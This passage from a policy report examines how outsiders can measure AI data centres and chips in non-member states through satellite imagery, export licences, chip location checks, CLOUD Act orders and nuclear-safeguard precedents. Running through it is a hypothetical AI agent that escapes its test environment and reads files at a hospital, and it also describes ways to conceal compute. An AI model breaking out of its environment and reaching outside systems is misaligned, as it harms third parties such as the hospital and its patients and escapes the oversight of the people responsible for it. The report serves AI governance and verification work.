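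Alexander (2026), in *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*, finds that state-backed entities lead the largest projects in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. A government that backs the company that owns the chips can probably find out how many there are by asking. Unlike Malaysia, which might need help collecting the figures, a Gulf government would need a reason to share them.

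### The review of 775 data-centre projects

Richardson and colleagues wanted to know how often foreign companies, especially American ones, run data centres outside the United States. They searched 193 countries and found 775 projects in 123 of them. They used one standard question to ask Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each country had any "sovereign compute projects" such as data centres, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies. If Perplexity found nothing clear, they searched Google and industry databases. They took the facts from news articles, government announcements and industry reports instead of Perplexity's summaries, and manually reviewed the data that a script extracted. They stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024.

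A company counted as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services from it, but not if it had only lent money or sold hardware. The researchers started from a list of well-known firms, including Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Huawei and Orange, and checked each case. Because few projects disclosed their chips, they used investment value as a rough substitute for computing capacity. Investment totalled $360 billion, including planned projects.

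| Operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese, including inside China | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic, elsewhere | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than one in five projects but nearly half by value, because their projects cost more on average. Their share of value is very uncertain because the projects in the last row have no known operator. It would be 84% if American companies operated all of those projects and 48% if they operated none. Among projects with a known operator, it was about 75%.

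The researchers also estimated the American share of worldwide capacity. Synergy Research Group had put 54% of that capacity inside the United States. Adding 48% of the remaining 46% gives about 76% that is either on American soil or under an American operator. The researchers call this a rough approximation and warn that it may be too high because Chinese projects are underreported. A later figure from Epoch AI is similar, though it measures ownership of chips. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of global AI compute.

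The paper reports that foreign companies operated about 53% of the value, but this figure includes Chinese firms inside China. Without them, the foreign share is about 49%.

The search asked about "sovereign" projects, so it probably found more of those that governments promote and fewer ordinary commercial ones, a bias the researchers do not discuss. The dataset is also dated. The search ended before the AI buildings at Nusajaya opened, when the big Gulf campuses were still to come. Some planned projects are also delayed or never built. The researchers found reports of serious setbacks for 12% of all projects and 30% of those in Malaysia.

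The definition of an operator covers companies that hold very different information. Equinix, which is on the researchers' list, mostly rents out space and power to customers who bring their own machines. It can say who each customer is and how much electricity they use. Amazon's cloud business rents out the machines themselves and has records of each account. An American operator like Equinix is much less useful to someone investigating an incident than one like Amazon.

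Coverage also varies among the most relevant host countries. Saudi Arabia had both American and Chinese operators. India had more than $10 billion in projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator, so an outside government would have fewer companies to approach there.

### What outsiders can measure without consent

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reviews ways of checking that states keep agreements on AI. It rates many of them, including registers of chips, inspectors who count chips and cameras inside data centres, as highly feasible technically. However, the review assumes that governments strongly want to cooperate, and a state that has joined no agreement would not let the inspectors in. That leaves satellite images, which the review considers usable within a year, and intelligence work such as recruiting informants,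 analysing power grids and breaking into networks. An AI safety institute can buy satellite images, but it would have to ask its government's intelligence agencies for the rest.

According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI learns of a site from news reports, company announcements or social media, then looks for it in free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2. These images are frequent but coarse, and are good enough to date the clearing of land and the start of building. To examine the equipment, Epoch AI buys sharper images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less.

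Three visible features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: large cooling units on the roof or beside the building, rows of backup generators, and an electricity substation. In China, the substation is often inside its own building, but the cables leading out of it remain visible.

Cooling equipment is the most informative feature, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that a unit's type, its floor area, and the number and width of its fans predict how much heat it can remove. To estimate the IT power, which is the power available to the computers, Epoch multiplies the capacity of one unit by the number of units, then divides by an overhead factor for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies and lighting.

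At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. This almost exactly matched the capacity implied by the water flow stated in a permit. In other cases where Epoch had a figure for comparison, its model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of that figure. Epoch thinks its estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so an estimate of 100 MW would usually mean a true value between 71 and 140 MW.

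Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch first mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin for evaporative towers and calculated 1.5 GW, which was impossible for a building of that size. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that a second team would find it hard to repeat Epoch's work because Epoch has not published detailed instructions for analysing the images.

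Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that satellite images were unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others. Epoch's later work at Horinger is more encouraging. Two of the site's three zones have the heavy cooling that AI chips need, and the third does not. Epoch also used the coloured streaks that moving fans leave in satellite images, and the cars parked outside, to work out when buildings began operating. However, Huawei was not trying to hide the site, and Scher and Thiergart were considering governments that would try to hide theirs.

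Public documents fill some of the gaps. American local governments often publish permits that give the number of generators, though practice elsewhere varies widely. Even a country that shares little about AI may release useful facts through ordinary administration. In September 2026, for example, a local government in Inner Mongolia announced that one of the Horinger buildings had passed a completion step. Grid companies also sometimes announce large new connections.

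Companies disclose a lot about their data centres to attract customers and investors. DayOne said it had 120 MW in operation in Johor at the end of 2024 and 390 MW by January 2026. It also posted a video from Batam showing fans turning on all three buildings, which Epoch used as evidence that the buildings were operating. A company that did not need outside money would have less reason to publish such information.

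Trade records provide limited evidence about data centres. Customs statistics usually group AI servers with other computers, so a jump in imports shows that a lot of equipment arrived but not what kind. The first destination country on the paperwork may also be only a transit point.

### Estimating the number of chips

An outsider who knows the power of a site can estimate how many chips it holds:

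chips ≈ site power × share in use ÷ (overhead factor × power per chip with its server)

Suppose a site has a capacity of 100 MW, or 100,000 kW, all taken up by chips. If each chip with its share of the server needs 1.4 kW, and the overhead factor, which covers cooling and other equipment outside the servers, is 1.2, the site would hold 100,000 ÷ (1.2 × 1.4), or about 60,000 chips. If chips take up only 70% of the capacity and each needs 2.0 kW, the number falls to about 29,000. If they take up all of it and each needs 1.3 kW, the number rises to about 64,000.

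The 1.4 kW figure suits the H100. Epoch estimates that the first two AI buildings at Nusajaya have 50 MW of IT power for the equivalent of 34,000 H100s, or about 1.5 kW per H100. This only checks consistency, because Epoch infers the number of chips from the power with a similar formula.

Newer chips need more power. Epoch's list of GPU clusters allows about 2.0 kW of site power, including overhead, for each Nvidia B200 and 2.4 kW for each chip in a GB200 system. A 100 MW site would then hold about 50,000 B200s or 42,000 chips in GB200 systems. Both figures fall within the range of 29,000 to 64,000, but 60,000 is too high for a site that opened in 2026 with current Nvidia hardware.

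Epoch uses an overhead factor of 1.2 for very large companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others. DayOne is in the second group, so the low estimate drops from 29,000 to 25,000. If the 100 MW figure came from counting fans, its uncertainty widens the range further.

The share in use is the part of a site's capacity that the operator has filled with chips, whether or not those chips are running. Epoch AI assumed about 76% for Horinger, based on a report of how many racks in the area were occupied. It also says that data centres consume on average 60 to 80% of their capacity because of idle time and maintenance. An estimate that starts from capacity should not subtract this idle time. Someone who knows only the average electricity consumption should divide it by 0.6 to 0.8 to get capacity before applying the formula.

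Even a perfect count of chips would be a poor measure of compute. Batam and Horinger have nearly the same computing performance, but Horinger uses more than twice the power because its Huawei chips do less work per watt. The range above is also less alarming once chip type is considered. By Epoch's figures, a B200 does the work of about 2.3 H100s, so if the 29,000 chips at the low end were B200s, they would match about 66,000 H100s. The two ends of the range would then describe sites with roughly equal compute. An outsider who wants to know what a site can do should therefore put more effort into identifying the chips than into refining the count.

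The estimate is good enough to tell whether a site could train a large model. Epoch estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. 60,000 H100s running at 40% of their rated 8-bit speed could do that in about four months. A government that sees such a site begin operating in a non-member state therefore knows that someone there could train a model of that scale within months, but not whether anyone is doing so.

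### Tenants, workloads and incidents

Nobody outside the companies involved can reliably tell who rents the chips in a data centre. AI developers rent from cloud companies under contracts that are often secret, and a tenant can leave without any change visible from above. At Nusajaya, Epoch AI does not know who owns the chips either. The problem also arises in more open states. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) lists Google DeepMind as the user of a well-documented site in Nebraska, but marks this as speculative.

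Images also cannot show whether chips are training a model or serving one to users, since both produce heat. Power readings might help, because the two kinds of work can load the chips differently. But the readings would have to come from the operator or the grid company, and Scher and Thiergart think a determined state could disguise training as ordinary use by, for example, running it 20% slower.

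Test results and accidents leave no trace visible from outside. During the three hours when the agent was copying or reading files at the hospital, satellite images of the data centre in country B would have looked the same as on any other night. If the company had tested its model beforehand and found a tendency to break out of closed environments, the evidence would be in a document on the company's servers.

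The hospital's technicians have 14 internet addresses in their logs, a kind of evidence that satellite images can't provide. Public registers list which organisation holds each block of addresses, so the technicians could probably trace these to the data-centre firm in B within minutes and write to it directly. The firm might help, if only because it does not want its machines used to attack hospitals. But it would have no duty to name its customer to a foreign institute, and privacy law or its contract might forbid it from doing so.

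### Small, scattered and concealed sites

Epoch's database, one of the most thorough public efforts to document AI data centres, covers sites with an estimated 45% of the world's AI compute as of November 2026, though the true figure could be between 30% and 78%. Epoch says that sites below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of compute. Some larger buildings are also hard to assess. Amazon's standard data centres can hold tens of thousands of its own AI chips but have no obvious fans on the outside. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat.

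A state or company that wanted to avoid notice could divide a large training run among separate sites. Scher and Thiergart give 5,000 chips as an example of a cluster that could join others in such a run, and expect progress in distributed training to make this easier. By the formula above, 5,000 chips need between 8 and 12 MW. Twelve such sites would hold 60,000 chips, and each would look much like a cold store or a small factory. Coordinating them over long distances would cost money and slow the training, so commercial developers have little reason to do it at present, but somebody trying to evade an agreement that restricted large training runs would have a reason.

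Hiding chips in a data centre that also does ordinary work might be simpler still. An outsider would see the cooling and the power connection but have to guess how much of the capacity was for AI. A government could also put the cooling equipment under a roof, or use a site that already had a large power supply for another reason.

Scher and Thiergart conclude that an agreement should not rely mainly on searching for secret data centres, because hiding compute is too easy. They prefer to track chips from the factory. They say searching may work if the only sites that matter have more than about 50,000 chips, or at least 84 MW by the formula. Satellites can largely find the data centres in a host state that has joined nothing but is building openly, as Malaysia is. Scher and Thiergart think a whistleblower could expose a concealed site. Dozens or hundreds of people have to build and maintain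 a data centre, and some of them will be foreign contractors who go home afterwards.

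## Getting data through chip suppliers and operating companies

Country B may refuse to help the hospital's technicians, but it probably did not make the chips in its data centre, and a foreign firm may run the centre. Other governments therefore have two ways to get information without B's agreement. A supplier state can make reporting a condition of selling the chips, and the home state of an operator or developer can order that company to disclose what it does abroad. The United States is the most important country for both, because American companies design most of the world's AI chips and run many of the data centres outside its borders.

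### What exporters tell Washington

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides on export licences. A company that wants to ship controlled AI chips tells BIS what it is sending, how many, who is buying them, who will use them and for what purpose, so BIS learns who wanted the chips even if it refuses the application. BIS can also approve the application, with or without conditions such as limits on who may use the chips or a security standard for the building that houses them.

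Before November 2026, suppliers needed a US licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). They also needed one to supply any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo ("restricted countries" below), even if the company's data centre was elsewhere. An interim rule that took effect on 19 November extended the licence requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). BIS considers the risk of diversion (chips ending up with an unauthorised user) unusually high in these five countries.

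Shipments to recipients in the five countries need no licence if the recipient has an American headquarters or parent, but the exporter must report them to BIS every month. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the report lists the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further end users, the product, its processing performance, the quantity and the date.

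Oracle's site at Batam should qualify for this exemption. For new deliveries there, BIS would receive the exact numbers that Epoch AI has to estimate from power and cooling. The reports would not cover chips that Oracle installed before the rule, or show who rents them.

BIS also checks some shipments after delivery, and posts export control officers abroad to do this. These officers have no right to enter a building in another country, so they need the host's consent to visit. BIS can respond to a refusal by restricting future exports. Under a policy it adopted in October 2022, a company whose government prevents a check for 60 days can go on a public list of unverified buyers. After another 60 days, the company can go on the Entity List, which cuts it off from most controlled American goods.

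Companies that break the rules face fines or prosecution in the United States, and foreign ones can lose access to American technology. The November rule also puts pressure on governments. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* reports that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may consider restricting imports from them. When BIS reviews licences for the five countries, it will consider how well each cooperates on enforcement. A host country that has joined no AI agreement therefore still has a strong reason to answer the US government's questions.

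### Rules on who rents the chips

The most novel part of the November rule concerns tenants, meaning companies that rent chips. Companies from restricted countries could not buy the best American chips, but for several years they appeared able to rent them legally in Southeast Asia. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links demand for these rentals to the rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the top importers of AI chips.

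A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to companies from restricted countries. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800 (1,979 × 8), and the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of 750, citing TechCrunch.

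By the formula used earlier, 760 H100s need about 1.3 MW, less than 0.3% of the power at Nusajaya, so no satellite could pick out such a tenant. They would take about 26 years to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's, so the threshold is low enough to catch any restricted tenant attempting one, including a tenant that splits the work among linked data centres.

To show that it has no such knowledge, an exporter must obtain information about the data centre's know-your-customer checks, including whether people or companies in restricted countries own or control any of its customers. According to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use if the data centre will not provide this information. The rule also applies to chips already delivered. A data centre that starts renting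 above the threshold to a restricted company needs BIS's permission, even if its owner had no part in the original purchase. Data centres that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the rule's effective date, to get a licence.

Most of the answers stay in the exporter's files unless BIS asks for them, and they are mainly about ownership. If the company in A is British or American, it passes the check whatever model it is running, and nobody has to record that it is testing an agent. BIS gets direct reports on tenants only from suppliers that rely on the exemption for product-recommendation systems. These suppliers must tell BIS who the customer is and how much compute it gets.

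The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS used to advise that its regulations didn't cover renting out computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it assumed it needed one. BIS now maintains that a 2023 rule already covered some of these rentals. A court might disagree. The details could also change, since BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

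The November rule also formally abolished an earlier scheme that would have suited safety oversight better, because operators know much more than exporters about what happens in a data centre. In January 2025 the Biden administration offered operators a single authorisation to build data centres in many countries if they accepted limits on where they put their chips and reported to BIS, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the wider rule, and no replacement puts a general reporting duty on operators.

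### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require a way to check where a chip is now, whereas a licence records where it was supposed to go. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that the bill would accept inspections, sworn statements by companies, or a signal the chip sends when it connects to the internet.

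One way to make the signal hard to fake is to time it. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 4 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 400 km away. Someone can delay an answer to make a chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem closer without copying the key. A server in Singapore could confirm that a chip had not gone to China, but it would need help from other servers to tell whether the chip was in Johor or Batam, since both are close to Singapore.

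In March 2026, the American semiconductor industry's association called the bill's requirements untested and potentially unworkable. But Bill Foster, a congressman co-sponsoring the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could comply. Nvidia has not confirmed this. According to Infobae, a September analysis by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found the signal to be the cheapest of the three methods.

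The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), the committee's version does not force companies to add tracking or remote shut-off technology, and it counts some existing security practices as compliance. The Commerce Department would have a year to write rules on reporting unauthorised movements and changes of end user. On 3 December, the last congressional leader whose approval was needed agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act, according to Maggie Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* for Bloomberg. Congress still had to pass the act, so location verification was likely but not yet law, and even if enacted it would not show what a chip was computing.

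### The United Arab Emirates

In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates agreed on a framework for technology cooperation that included the planned data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Karen Freifeld, Reuters, 2026) describes a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips. Shipments still needed licences, which were contentious in Washington, partly because Emirati companies might serve Chinese customers.

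In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each for G42, the Emirates' main AI company, and Saudi Arabia's Humain. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) mentions that some Emirati companies developed their own compliance programmes to meet American demands on physical security, cybersecurity and diversion. At that stage, the supplier route was working roughly as intended, with BIS receiving promises and reports in exchange for access to chips.

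On 10 July 2026 BIS removed the licence requirement for many of the most important buyers. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) covers Emirati government agencies, G42, its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI) with their subsidiaries. Other buyers, including unlisted state-owned corporations, still need a licence.

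Approval for G42 and Core42 lapses on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. To keep it, they must become American companies by then or apply again, though Morgan Lewis notes that the rule does not define what becoming American involves. G42 plans to become an American company with mostly American investors, according to *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal report published in Hindustan Times. Washington would then have legal authority over G42 as an American company, though it would lose some of the leverage it has over G42 as a foreign buyer.

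BIS expects the July rule to reduce licence applications by about 50 a year, so it will learn less about planned shipments. It still has an export control officer in the country, and exporters must still keep records of shipments under licences and licence exceptions for five years. The approval does not override controls on particular end uses, including the November rule on tenants, so Nvidia would still have to ask G42 about large Chinese customers. The information goes to exporters and BIS. Neither rule provides for sending it to the evaluation network, and the Emirati government would have to get its own figures from the companies.

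The July rule had little to do with AI safety. BIS cited the UAE's support in the war against Iran, its trade and investment, and its commitment to export controls. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Wall Street Journal that being a good partner against Iran did not show that a country could keep a data centre secure. Democrats in Congress also objected to financial ties between the Trump family and the Emirati official who controls G42. The White House denied any conflict of interest. A supplier that uses chips to reward allies can give up reporting requirements in exchange for something unrelated to safety.

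No other state in the Middle East has the same status, as Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* noted at the time. Saudi Arabia still needs licences, so the United States may for now learn more about planned deliveries to Humain than about those to G42.

### Malaysia under tighter rules

According to Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports*, two American senators asked the Commerce Department in March 2026 to consider suspending licences for advanced Nvidia chips bound for China and for intermediaries in Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam and Singapore. Prosecutors had just charged three people with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. In an earlier case, prosecutors alleged that chips had passed through Thailand and Malaysia.

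The November rule then made Malaysia one of the five new licence countries. If the owner of the chips at Nusajaya is neither American nor from a restricted country, BIS will now learn its name when someone applies for a licence to send it more chips. The owner's name is one of the details missing from Epoch AI's entry for the site, but BIS might never make it public.

Malaysia is also starting to collect its own data. The week before BIS announced the rule, the country's trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. The timing suggests that American pressure played a part, though Malaysia also has to plan its electricity supply. Malaysia's data may be more useful to other countries than the BIS rule, because Malaysia could share the figures with ASEAN or anyone else without asking BIS.

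### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

The United States has also been building a group of countries around chip supply chains, called Pax Silica. The Emirates and the Netherlands attended its founding summit in December 2025 but did not sign the declaration, according to KBS World's *Pax Silica*. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists both among the group's 21 members (counting the EU) as of June 2026. The list also includes Kazakhstan, a founding member of WAICO.

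Ten members (the United States and the nine partners named earlier) signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the text. The signatories agree on the need to protect technology whose theft or illicit transfer would give hostile actors a military, intelligence or economic advantage. They also agree on the need to protect the infrastructure that AI supply chains depend on, such as ports, power supplies and communications networks, and reaffirm the importance of cooperating on enforcement.

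The declaration does not oblige anyone to share safety data, and its central passage states only a "common understanding". It lists the unauthorised exposure of data as a danger but does not mention model evaluations or incident reports. The best opening is the working group on AI security and resilience, one of five proposed, whose members could decide to exchange incident reports. More members may join that work, as Anews reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the declaration the following week.

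Membership does not guarantee easier access to chips. Singapore signed on 15 November, and BIS announced a day later that advanced chips going there would need a licence.

China objects to the grouping itself. Its foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, criticised exclusive groupings and said that AI should benefit all humanity and that countries should not divide along ideological lines, VOA reported. Her objection has some force for safety data, because a hospital in Tanzania would be no better off if the working group exchanged warnings only among members. But American officials would be unlikely to accept China in a group that aims, among other things, to stop rivals from acquiring chip technology. It would be easier to keep discussion of technology transfer within Pax Silica and send incident warnings through a channel open to everyone.

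### Orders to operators and developers

A home state can deal directly with its own companies instead of going through the chips. The best-known law of this kind is the American CLOUD Act of 2018, which Congress passed after Microsoft contested a warrant for emails stored in Ireland. It requires providers of communications or remote computing services under American jurisdiction to hand over data in their possession or control, wherever the data is stored. Renting out AI chips probably counts as remote computing, but renting out only space and power probably does not.

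To obtain data from a company's foreign data centres under the CLOUD Act, investigators need a warrant for the contents of an account, or another form of legal process for less sensitive records. If the data-centre firm in B were American and prosecutors were investigating the break-in, they could probably obtain the tenant's name, payment details and stored logs without asking B. But they could not use the act to require a monthly list of everyone training large models.

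If C wanted the records itself, it would normally send a request for legal assistance to Washington, which can take months. The CLOUD Act also allows agreements that let a foreign government's investigators send orders in serious criminal cases directly to American providers. The first such agreements to take effect were with Britain and Australia. For a state with an agreement, this might be the fastest legal way to find out who rented chips in an uncooperative country, if the provider was American.

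In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a broader duty for cloud companies. American providers would have to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one trained a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The proposal was still not final in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order behind the reporting requirement. The November 2026 rule revives some of the customer checks, but it sorts tenants by nationality, whereas the older proposal also covered what they were training.

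California has come closer to regulating safety itself. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, wherever the chips are. However, most of the incidents it covers involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk. The hospital case, in which two operations were postponed and nobody was hurt, would probably not qualify. The office must also produce an anonymised annual summary from 2027, which any government will be able to read.

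Contracts can fill some of the gap. Katten advises data centres to ask customers what they will use the compute for, including model training, and to reserve the right to audit, suspend or terminate their service. A similar contract could require a tenant to tell the data centre within 24 hours if an AI agent reaches an outside system, and let the data centre warn the victim. Such a contract would work in any host state whose law allowed it. But a data centre short of tenants may not insist on terms its competitors leave out.

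Developers can also report voluntarily, as the companies that signed the Paris Call have said they will. A short warning from them could reach the hospital before any court issues an order, but companies are least likely to keep that promise when they would prefer to hide a failure.

### Host laws and data embassies

A host state can make disclosure illegal. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. The EU's data protection law limits the effect of foreign orders for personal data unless the orders are based on an international agreement. Data-localisation laws, which require companies to keep certain data in the country, can have a similar effect if they also ban sending copies abroad.

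An American court can weigh a foreign secrecy law against the need for the evidence, but it may still enforce an order to disclose it. A company that could not obey both would probably consider where it had more staff and money at risk. For routine reporting, companies can avoid much of the conflict by leaving out personal data and customers' files. Few secrecy laws were written to cover the number of chips in a building, although a government could classify that too.

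Some hosts are moving in the opposite direction by creating data embassies, sites where the host agrees to let another state's law govern the data. Estonia set up the first one in 2017, in Luxembourg, to keep copies of important government databases safe if Estonia were attacked. Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's permission. A draft law that Saudi Arabia published in April 2025 would extend the idea to commercial data centres, including ones where a foreign state's law applies to customers' content.

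If the data centre in B were a data embassy under A's law, A could order the company to hand over the tenant's records without putting it in breach of B's law. C would benefit if A were willing to share them. But B would have given up some of its power to investigate, so if A were also outside the reporting body, C would have nobody left to ask. An agreement on a data embassy should therefore let the host state demand basic facts about a serious incident, such as which tenant was responsible and whether the attack has stopped.

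### Where the information ends up

The table shows what each source could add in the hospital case.

| Source | Who receives the information first | What it could add |
|---|---|---|
| Licence application or monthly export report | BIS | Who bought the chips, and how many |
| Know-your-customer records under the November rule | The exporter; BIS if it asks | Whether restricted owners stand behind any tenant |
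| Chip location check, if the bill passes | Probably the chip maker, then the Commerce Department | The country where the chips are |
| CLOUD Act order to an American operator | American investigators | The tenant's name, and perhaps the agent's logs |
| Incident report under California law | A state office | The developer's account, if the incident is serious enough |
| Contract clause or voluntary warning | The data centre, or the victim | How to stop the attack, and perhaps its cause |

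The export rules produce the most regular information but the least about safety. They are meant to keep certain companies from getting or using chips, and they do not require reports on test results, faulty safeguards or escaped agents. BIS could make such reports a condition of a licence, but it would then need staff who could judge them, and exporters would have to pass the reporting duty on to operators and tenants with whom they may have no contract.

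None of the first five sources sends information to an international body. American law keeps licence applications confidential unless the Commerce Secretary decides that releasing them is in the national interest, and evidence from a criminal investigation is often secret. Sharing is easier in practice than these rules suggest, because NIST, which houses the American member of the evaluation network, is in the same department as BIS. The secretary could approve the release of yearly totals of AI chips for each host state, without naming buyers. This would give other members better figures than satellites can provide, with little harm to any company. But the American government may prefer to keep the advantage of knowing more than everyone else.

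Supplier states also lose leverage when buyers have alternatives. China has built what MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes as the world's fastest supercomputer using only domestic chips. Huawei's chips need extra power, which would deter a host with expensive electricity but might matter less to a Gulf state with plenty of energy. If American conditions drove that state to buy Chinese chips, any export records would be in Beijing, and the United States would have to rely on methods such as counting cooling fans in overhead images.

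Host governments have a reasonable complaint about sovereignty. A foreign agency decides which customers may rent machines on their territory, collects information about local companies, and can change the terms after the chips are installed. The host has no vote on these rules and may never see the data. The United States replies that nobody has to buy American chips, that the conditions bind only companies, so the host can still make its own laws, and that export controls would be easy to evade without them. BIS called the November rule "a logical extension of existing controls".

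This reply is convincing for new sales, where the buyer knows the conditions and can walk away. It is much less convincing for chips that a data centre bought before November 2026, when BIS's published advice treated renting out compute as outside its rules. The threat of import restrictions also weakens the claim that only companies are affected. A supplier could answer part of the complaint by giving the host state a copy of every report about data centres on its territory. The host state would then learn what those data centres contained, and could pass the figures to an international body even if the supplier did not.

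## How other treaty regimes have dealt with non-members

Governments put conditions on the sale of nuclear reactors long before anyone did so for AI chips, and they usually asked an international agency to check that buyers met them. Later regimes found other ways to get information from states that had not joined. Members of the ozone treaty restricted trade with non-members but exempted those whose data showed they were following its rules. Tax authorities reviewed non-members as if they had joined and published the ratings.

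### Nuclear safeguards, one plant at a time

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, requires parties without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their civil nuclear material. Safeguards are the accounts, reports and inspections the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody is diverting material to weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined the NPT, but all three belong to the IAEA.

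To inspect a state's nuclear plants, the IAEA needs a safeguards agreement with that state. Membership alone is not enough, and the IAEA can sign an agreement with a non-member. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *IAEA Membership, Safeguards Agreements, and Additional Protocols* (2021, updated 2024) lists an agreement with Andorra in force since 2010 but no membership date for the country.

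India, Israel and Pakistan have an older type of agreement that covers only the plants, material and equipment it names. It follows IAEA circular INFCIRC/66. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints the 1968 version. The circular provides for safeguards when the IAEA itself has supplied something, when a state volunteers, or when all the states in a supply deal ask for them. Suppliers often asked for safeguards. For example, the United States and Canada wanted them on the power reactors they sold to India at Tarapur and in Rajasthan, and India accepted because it wanted the reactors.

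The IAEA gets its information in stages. Before a plant receives safeguarded material, the state sends the IAEA the plant's design so that the agency can judge whether it will be able to track the material there. The state and the IAEA agree on which records the plant will keep, and the plant must keep them for at least two years. The state uses these records to compile regular reports on what material it has, where it is, and how it has used the plant. Inspectors then audit the records and independently check the amount of material.

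The state must also send a special report "without delay" after any unusual incident that damages a plant or causes the loss of safeguarded material, or could have done so. A state outside the NPT can therefore have to report accidents and near misses because it bought a reactor. The American chip rules impose no similar duty on data centres.

The IAEA may not pass what it learns to other states, except for what its Board of Governors needs for its work. It needs a Board decision even to publish a summary list of safeguarded items. A supplier that demands safeguards therefore mostly receives the IAEA's conclusion and never sees the plant's records. This probably made the demand easier to accept. India was letting in an agency it belonged to, whereas a Malaysian data centre that answers questions for the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is dealing with a foreign government.

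Safeguards also follow the material. If a reactor burns safeguarded uranium, the plutonium it produces normally comes under safeguards too, and the state may not send it abroad until the IAEA is satisfied about where it is going. Under the circular, if safeguarded fuel supplies less than 30% of the fissile atoms in a reactor, the IAEA covers only a matching share of the plutonium, so at 20% it covers a fifth. This would be hard to copy for AI. A company might do a fifth of a training run on reported chips, but there is no matching fifth of the model to inspect. The finished model can also be sent abroad over the internet in an afternoon.

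### What item-by-item safeguards achieved

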